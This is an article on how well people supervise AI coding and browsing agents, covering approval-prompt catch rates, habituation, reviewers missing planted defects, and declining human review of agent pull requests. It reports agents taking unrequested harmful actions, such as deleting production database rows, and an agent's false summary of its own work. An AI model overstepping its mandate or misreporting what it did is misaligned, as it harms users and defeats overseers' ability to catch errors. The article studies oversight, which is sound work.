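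Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. It reported catch rates from the experiment but no false alarm rates, so the results don't show how many sound commands the testers or auto mode would have stopped. Anthropic's engineering article includes a false alarm rate for an earlier version of auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In the same article, Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who already approve every action carefully. In its August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

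Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the planted commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads.

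In other experiments, people did much better than 13.6%. When Yan asked one group of participants about every action, they blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. They saw only 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. Their decisions also depended on the type of action. Of 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but unlikely to do harm, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

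### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. The earlier engineering article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. But a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were sound, so the rate alone isn't enough to establish this.

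When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. So people do push back on the agent when it shows them something they can assess. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject one because she would prefer a different order of work, whereas a command that lists the files in a folder is seldom a matter of taste. The gap therefore probably reflects both how closely users paid attention and how much they had to object to.

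Anthropic also looked at harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged auto mode sessions, the share was 2.4%.

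Users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. People who work on production systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, serious cases would make up a smaller share of them even if auto mode prevented nothing. The result is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

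People describe their own behavior more flatteringly. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

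Of the respondents, 76.6% also said they check requests more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session should trigger this kind of check, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved one. Perhaps people take more care with their own systems. They may also overestimate how often they notice that a request is unusual, since they must first look at the request.

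### Why people stop looking

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb if the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. People can likewise get used to approving an agent's commands before reading them, because the prompt appears in the same place with the same buttons and the right answer is nearly always yes.

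Research on sustained attention suggests that people can also miss rare events when they have to watch for them over a long period. In an experiment on simulated video surveillance, described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours. Approval prompts differ from the signals used in much of this research. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, classic studies used signals that soon vanish, while a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A prompt also stays in view until the supervisor responds, so the risk is answering too soon rather than looking away at the wrong moment.

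Studies of visual search are therefore a closer comparison. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner kept the search task the same but varied how often a target appeared among distracting items. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Mitroff and Biggs studied still rarer targets with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-ray images of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science article *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million trials. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Missing an item in a game has no real consequences, but *Reducing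 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets more often.

A person can miss a target because it is hard to tell from its surroundings, or because they require too much evidence before reporting it. Psychologists call the ability to tell targets from non-targets sensitivity, and the amount of evidence a person requires the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether the rarity of targets affects sensitivity or the criterion. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 on a standardised scale on which 0.8 usually counts as large, making people more inclined to report that nothing was there. There was no reliable change in sensitivity.

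If the same holds for approval prompts, many supervisors could tell a dangerous command from a safe one when shown the two side by side, but after hundreds of sound requests they would need a stronger reason to refuse. Teaching them what dangerous commands look like would then help less than one might expect. This inference extends a finding about pictures to text, and nobody has yet confirmed it for approval prompts.

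Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Approving an agent's actions has a similar effect, because after the user clicks "allow", the agent carries on and nothing seems to go wrong, even if the action had a silent defect. The direction of the average shift is more certain than its size, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that journals published striking results and left out others. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and few experiments went below 1%.

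Attention may matter more than this account suggests. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and recorded when their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, approving actions in shorter sessions might help. But a shifted criterion would persist after a break, because the user would still expect the next request to be harmless.

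Most attempts to correct the problem have had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms. Other research that Caruso and colleagues cite found a benefit from delaying responses, so the evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from a timer on the "allow" button, but it gives no strong reason to expect a large one.

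### One dangerous action in 1,000 prompts

A team that answers 100 prompts a day answers 25,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one action in every 1,000 is dangerous, 25 of those prompts are for dangerous actions. The team would stop about 3 of them and approve the other 22 at the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%. It would stop about 1 at the 5% rate from late in a session. Auto mode, which catches 89%, would stop about 22.

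Reviewing actions takes just as much time when few of them are dangerous. If each answer takes 16 seconds, roughly the median for the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study, the team spends about 110 hours a year on prompts, or nearly three working weeks, to stop three actions. More careful reading would take more than 200 hours, and would be worth it only if the team could keep it up through all the sound requests in between.

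Experience can also mislead the team. If dangerous actions occur at random, at an average rate of one per 1,000 prompts, a member who answers 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of seeing none. She could approve everything, be right every time, and reasonably conclude that the prompts are a formality. A colleague who read every command over the same period would have no better record, so a manager would find it hard to tell the two apart, or to decide whether to blame the one who eventually approves a dangerous action.

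At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the automated reviewer would block about 100 sound actions a year along with the 22 dangerous ones. That is tolerable because the agent can often find another way. If a person examined the blocked actions, almost one in five would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions, so the dangerous ones would be much easier to find.

These calculations combine figures from different settings, and the rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption because nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary office work. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the team would take ten times as long for each dangerous action it stopped, and research on rare targets suggests it would also stop a smaller share of them.

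### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy suggests that people who stop answering prompts may still be supervising the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent almost twice as often as new ones, which would be unlikely if they had simply stopped caring. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each step before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

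The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this some support. More than two thirds of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents mid-task, and about half check the result afterwards. Some interviewees paid less attention to prompts because they had confined the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage. Someone who does this has replaced one control with another, so her high approval rate is weak evidence of how diligent she is.

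But interruptions may rise with experience simply because more experienced users have switched off the approval prompts. Users who answer every prompt can stop the agent by refusing an action, but once the prompts are off, they can only interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore increase even if people wanted to stop the agent as often as before. Testing whether experienced users watch more closely would require counting refusals and interruptions together at each level of experience, but Anthropic published only the interruptions by experience.

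Anthropic names further complications. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The software's default settings at the time also pushed beginners towards approving each action, so part of the later change may be people adjusting the product to suit their preferences. Selection may also play a part, since users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to stay.

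The study also found that the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so less intervention can accompany better work. On the company's public interface for developers, however, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people approve individual actions least often on the tasks that are hardest to follow.

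Whether interruption can replace approval depends on what the agent does. A programmer who stops an agent after a bad edit can restore the previous version. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared irreversible, and for the rest a late correction may be good enough. A bank transfer is an exception, because the clerk who supervises the invoice agent could watch attentively, interrupt a few seconds after the payment and still lose the money. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to test, and that the shift from approval to interruption may be slower or take another form where checking the work requires the same expertise as doing it.

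None of these figures measures how many dangerous actions experienced users catch. An interruption counts the same whether the user stopped a deletion or lost patience, and neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows how many harmful actions went unnoticed. The August experiment measured catches, but only at the prompt and with people who had no stake in the code. To compare the methods, researchers would have to randomly assign people to approve each action or to monitor and interrupt, let them work on their own projects, and plant harmless errors to see who notices them in time.

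## Finding errors in finished work

In experiments published in 2026, people reviewing finished work missed many errors, including some that one well-chosen test would have exposed. They missed them despite having some advantages over people who answer approval prompts. They could see the whole result, no agent was waiting for their answer, and they could spend ten minutes on one doubtful figure.

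### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and followed its work through the standard trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although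 residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Neither assumption made the answer look odd, because a saving based on an invented price can still be a plausible amount. Many participants focused on the final answer, and some checked further only if something in it seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the result anyway.

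The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were right. A flowchart showed the agent's actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed requirements and assumptions and left out most of the process. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. For example, if the user wants the price of a train ticket for Friday, the agent must have searched for Friday. An assumption is a choice the agent made without being told, such as pricing a museum membership that doesn't cover guests.

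| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the list of requirements may have been easier to find. People who used the list took the longest and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of them complained that the list lacked context, but the missing context may have helped them if it led them to check the trace.

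The third study made a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four with the standard trace and four with a new interface, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two displays. The new interface added a list of requirements and assumptions to the trace, and clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The list marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

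Accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface to 77% with the new one, or two more correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came from two fewer false alarms, and that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They found errors faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were also more confident in their verdict, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old interface. That could matter at work, because a confident reviewer may be less likely to ask a colleague to look.

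With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show that such lists are useless. The time saved finding errors could also be due to chance, and the statistical evidence that confidence rose is only slightly stronger.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. In the invoice example, a list based on the agent's false summary would show a tick beside "delivery note confirms the goods", while a list based on the action log would show a question mark. Such lists are therefore likely to be safer if software fills them in from records that the model did not write.

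### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second Microsoft study, six participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One thought they might have followed a similar process. Another found the steps logical, "so I would believe it is correct".

This reasoning is partly sound, because a bad plan usually produces a bad result, and participants did catch some errors by noticing that a step was missing. But a good plan doesn't show that the agent carried out each step properly. To answer the aquarium question, an agent should find the prices of the passes and the day tickets, multiply the day ticket price by four and compare the totals. This plan is right even if the agent invents the youth price. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but can hide the invented price, which may explain why participants did worst with flowcharts.

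Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and its process looks reasonable in 63 of the 70 runs with right answers and 24 of the 30 with wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts every reasonable-looking run accepts 87 answers, 24 of them wrong. Reading all 100 traces has only reduced the error rate from 30% to about 28% among the answers she accepts, but she may now feel that she has checked the work.

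Other participants trusted a wrong answer because a screenshot appeared beside each claim. They took the screenshot's presence as evidence, and some did not open every screenshot. In the third study, people often checked the parts where they could be sure of the answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic does not show whether the agent used the right prices.

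Larger experiments with AI advice had similar results. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew they had a crucial piece of information that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The effect of showing reasoning was modest, and extensive reasoning made no reliable difference compared with brief reasoning. This suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasons than to how much the reasons explained.

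*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people accepted were wrong. The share was 41.9% among people who saw the model's reasoning trace, and lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. A supervisor could similarly ask the model for the best reasons its result might be wrong, although the model might leave out the one that matters.

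### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what reviewers do when nothing appears to be wrong. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it over, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

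Each participant completed two rounds and faced each of three conditions once per round. In the no-defect condition, the agent wrote correct code and the checks passed. In the silent-defect condition, the code broke a requirement but the checks still passed. In the blatant-defect condition, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants repaired 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall.

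In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. But anyone who entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would see a balance of 50 instead of the expected zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71 cases. Most of the misses came from checking the wrong thing. Laziness explains few of them, since people did more than run the required checks in 65 cases. In 23 cases, the extra effort was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 cases, people tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five people did not understand that evidence, and another four recognised the defect but failed to repair it. The remaining 26 repaired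 it, and two more people repaired a defect in some other way, for a total of 28 repairs.

The participants seldom realised they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.30 for repaired defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking people how sure they are of their work.

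Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work better, but only if the manager compares each answer with that person's usual answer. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the defect they repaired. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, since someone who always claims to be thorough may check no more than a modest colleague.

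Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of review would catch more errors. Participants were not typing for about 62% of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others. They may have been reading and thinking, which a company that measures diligence by clicks and keystrokes would count as inactivity.

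People did better in the second round. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had performed. One participant, who had been sure of all three, began to suspect traps after learning that one had failed. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement. Few reviewers get such prompt feedback in ordinary work, because a silent defect may take months to surface, if it ever does.

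A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants repaired 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they repaired only 1 of 11. A single success may have restored their trust. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, so a few weak reviewers could account for much of the difference. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the finding only suggestive. Overall, participants repaired about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after a visible failure.

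### When developers' shortcuts are sound

The shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers (passed tests, the agent's plan, skimming and trust) can each be reasonable under some conditions.

Passed tests are the most useful of these signals but also the easiest to overrate. One developer agreed on the tests with the agent in advance because test results were quicker to review than code. Another argued that developers could treat the code as a "complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the product manager wanted. This position is coherent, but that condition is hard to meet.

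How likely code is to be correct when it passes its tests depends on the share of defects the tests catch. Suppose 20 of 100 pieces of code have a defect and correct code always passes. If the tests catch half of the defects, 90 pieces pass and 10 of these (11%) are defective. If the tests catch nine in ten, 82 pieces pass and 2 of these (about 2%) are defective. The silent-defect tasks were designed so that the checks caught none of the planted defects, so passing was no evidence that code was free of them. A reviewer can roughly estimate the share of defects that tests catch by deliberately breaking the code in several ways and seeing how often the tests fail, which programmers call mutation testing.

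The tests also need to be independent of the code. An agent that mistakes refunds for cancellations may write code that ignores refunds, then write a test that passes when refunds are ignored. Someone who understands the requirement should decide the correct result before seeing the code's output. For an invoice agent, an accountant could prepare ten past invoices with known problems, including a short delivery, and record the correct payment for each. These expected results don't protect against errors if the agent can edit them.

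Developers who read an agent's tests instead of its code may still miss errors, because bad tests are hard to spot. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when a program runs. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

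Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding before the work begins, but a poor way to find out afterwards what the agent did. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. This approach would be reasonable if software compared the plan with the action log and reported any step without a matching entry.

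Skimming can give a reviewer good reason to reject work but much weaker reason to accept it, because it only reveals errors visible at the level of detail the reviewer reads. One developer looked at the name and inputs of every function and asked the agent whether the ones that seemed out of place were necessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were present and connected. These checks can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but code that ignores refunds can still have sensible names and a tidy diagram. The diagram can also repeat the agent's mistake, since the agent drew it.

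Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is the hardest shortcut to defend, because the reviewer stops checking where she is least able to notice mistakes. The developer who shipped a feature in a language he had just learned said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". He was diligent, but a beginner may not know what a subtle mistake in that language looks like. The shortcut makes sense for a prototype that nobody depends on, or when a colleague who knows the subject will review the work before it can do harm.

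### How far the laboratory results reach

In the third Microsoft study, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. If the verdicts were independent, that result would fit a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The real uncertainty is larger because each person gave several verdicts. A company can't use such a figure to predict how many errors its own staff will miss. But even this small sample shows that experienced users can miss consequential errors when a researcher has asked them to judge the answer and given them several minutes to do it.

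The choice of errors matters at least as much as the number of people. Dissanayake and colleagues planted six different silent defects. Nine of 12 people repaired the one that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 repaired a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall figure of 39% is an average across all six, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different figure. The weak link between confidence and success depends less on the mix of defects, because it appears both when the same kinds of task went well and when they went badly. The Microsoft studies used mistakes an agent had actually made, although the researchers still chose which tasks to include.

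Errors were also far more common in these studies than they would be with a good agent in ordinary use. Half of the answers in the third Microsoft study were wrong, and two thirds of the programming tasks began with a defect. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so reviewers at work could catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

People might catch more errors in familiar work. Participants judged questions they had not asked, in subjects they might know nothing about. A parent living in Seattle would be more likely to notice that the agent had used the price for visitors from another state. One of the programmers also said they would have checked more in a high-stakes task. But several participants in the Microsoft studies said they wouldn't make this much effort in daily life. It is hard to know which influence is stronger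 without watching people review real work.

### Reviews of agent-written code in practice

Software projects offer the best field data, because they record what happens to each proposed change. A developer or agent submits changes as a pull request, other people and automated reviewers can comment on it, and somebody merges it into the shared code or rejects it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI agents were the only reviewers of more than half of the rest, and people helped review about 16% of the total.

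In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the two groups' requests were reviewed at similar rates. There was no recorded review for 29% of the agents' requests and 35% of the people's. By Duma and colleagues' counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. Much of the 61% therefore reflects which projects used agents, and some of those projects may have reviewed little code of any kind. A developer can also read an agent's code closely and merge it without leaving a review, so a missing review doesn't always mean that nobody checked the code.

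However, people reviewed agents' code differently from human-written code. In the shared projects, 8% of the reviewed requests from agents and 25% of those from people had only human reviewers. About a quarter of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. The other comments include detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "done", so they don't show how carefully people read the code.

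*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also studied public projects and found that agents' pull requests received less review than people's, although the gap was narrowing. The typical agent request took less time to merge in every month studied. It is hard to tell from these results whether reviewers found the agents' code easier to approve or didn't look at it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only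 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline came from reviews in which somebody wrote a comment. People commented on 21% of pull requests, but there were three times as many pull requests, so they commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. They couldn't keep up with the increase, and the company sent more of the work to automated reviewers. The records do not show how carefully people read the code they approved without a comment.

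When people did review agents' code, it seems to have taken more effort. At this company, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments after the doubling target, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than similar requests by the same developer. He et al. found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations from other projects that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

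The decline in human review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly at the company, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures do not capture many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Reversals may also have fallen because people who review less notice fewer mistakes.

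*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked merged changes in public projects for 90 days and found large differences between coding agents. Projects reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human one. Codex also had the fewest recorded reviews, covering only about 5% of its pull requests, while Copilot had them for 51% and a reversal rate of 12.5%. Developers may have given Codex simpler tasks, or saved their attention for changes they expected to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that review is useless. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents have improved since then.

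Some problems stay in the code because no one reverses the change that introduced them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents, using SonarQube, which scans code for known kinds of fault, and found that the fixes had introduced new problems. Most were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. Agents that seemed to produce more problems had mostly submitted larger changes, which also give a reviewer more to read.

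## Catching errors that someone else made

Some kinds of error are caught mainly by a second person, but second checkers also miss many errors. When researchers plant errors in a document and ask people to check it, the average checker often finds fewer than half.

Someone reviewing work she didn't do doesn't share the assumptions that misled its author, but she also lacks what the author learned by doing it. The clerk who supervises the invoice agent never decided that an order marked "received" must have arrived in full, so she is free to doubt it, but nothing prompts her to because she never handled the delivery note.

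### Looking, noticing and recognising

To catch the short delivery, the clerk has to look at the delivery note, notice that 36 is not 40, and recognise the difference as an error. The clerk might not see it as an error, because the other four cartons could be on a second truck.

A failure at any of these steps loses the money, so her catch rate is the product of her success rates at each step. Suppose she opens the note for 60% of short deliveries, notices the difference in 90% of the notes she opens, and treats it as an error in 90% of the cases she notices. Her catch rate is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%. Training that made her notice every difference in the notes she opens would raise it only to 54%, while a rule that made her open every note would raise it to 81%.

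Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, similarly says that to detect an error, a person needs feedback about what happened, a reference value, and a way to compare the two. For the clerk, 36 is the feedback and 40 is the reference. Someone who doesn't know that the company ordered 40 cartons can read the delivery note carefully and see nothing wrong.

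Pliske, Woods and their co-authors (2005) point out that people often detect, define and diagnose a problem all at once. An experienced clerk, for example, may take in a number and its meaning together. Separating the steps is still useful for locating a failure. In the silent-defect study with Python programmers, the main difficulty was obtaining evidence of the defect. About half of the attempts produced none, but most people who did obtain evidence understood it.

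### When a fresh view helps

The classic evidence that a second person helps catch errors comes from nuclear power plants. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues, draws on several studies of simulated and real emergencies. When operators misjudged the state of the plant, it was mainly other crew members, coming to the problem fresh, who detected and corrected the mistake. The book gives no counts, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

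*Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) uses "fixation" to mean the failure to revise a judgement as new evidence arrives. The first judgement is usually reasonable given what people knew at the time. Some fixated people then keep rechecking the same instruments and don't look elsewhere, while others see the warning signs but explain them away. A colleague who arrives later has no earlier judgement to give up, which probably explains much of why newcomers catch errors that others miss.

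People tend to fixate in "garden path" problems, where strong early cues point to a plausible but wrong answer and weaker cues to the right one come later. An agent's trace can have the same structure. In the sample trace, the invoice and purchase order matched at the start, and the failed search for a delivery note appeared later as a line reading "0 results". A supervisor who reads from the top sees the evidence in the same order as the agent did, and may reach the same wrong conclusion. She would judge more independently if she started with the delivery note.

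A second person is most useful when the first person's intention was wrong, because people are fairly good at catching their own slips when the intention was sound. Alexander describes a 1984 experiment by Allwood in which 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They caught 87% of their own errors of execution but only 52% of their errors of method. Someone who writes 46 when she means 40 can compare the page with the number she had in mind, but if she chooses the wrong formula and applies it correctly, the result matches what she expected.

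In aviation, a pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude sees the altitude he expects on his altimeter. The air traffic controller can catch the error because she knows which altitude she assigned and can see where the aircraft is. Alexander cites a 1991 study by Degani and colleagues in which controllers detected 180 of 371 altitude deviations. In her own analysis of 245 incident reports from airline crews, pilots seemed to catch most slips themselves, but they usually needed a controller to catch forgotten actions and mistaken intentions. These reports exaggerate how much pilots depend on controllers, since a pilot who corrects an error within seconds has little reason to report it.

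An agent that misunderstands its instructions is like the pilot who misheard. Its actions agree with its plan, so it may find nothing wrong when it checks its own work. The person who set the task knows what she wanted, so she is well placed to see that the agent has solved a different problem. She has no such advantage in spotting a wrong figure in a file she hasn't read. A colleague who reviews the work without knowing the original request may have no advantage in catching either kind of error.

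Omissions are also hard for the person responsible to catch, because a missing action leaves nothing to see. In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses. More than a third were doses that a nurse had failed to give. The nurses noticed none of the 93. The observer was not necessarily more observant, since he was there to look for errors while the nurses were trying to finish their rounds. Any errors he missed would not be in the total.

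### Judging an argument as if it were someone else's

Nurses and observers differ in other ways besides who made the error. To isolate the effect of authorship, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own arguments while believing that a stranger had written them.

In the first experiment, 237 online participants answered five logic problems and justified each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers falsely told each participant that she had given a different answer, and presented her real answer and argument as someone else's.

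Just over half of the participants later said they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 42 of 64 arguments for wrong answers (66%) and 18 of 44 arguments for right ones (41%). In a second experiment, people had an extra chance to reconsider their answers before the swap. Of those who didn't notice the swap, 58% rejected their own argument.

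A reviewer with these results would have a catch rate of 66% and a false alarm rate of 41%. People were more critical of arguments they thought were someone else's, and they could partly tell the bad ones from the good ones. A false alarm rate of 41% would still be unworkable in most accounts departments.

Participants who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the swap, so excluding those who noticed left the main analysis with people who were weaker at the task than the full group. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, suggests that some of them may not have been paying attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they missed the swap, but it doesn't easily explain why they then rejected wrong arguments more often than right ones.

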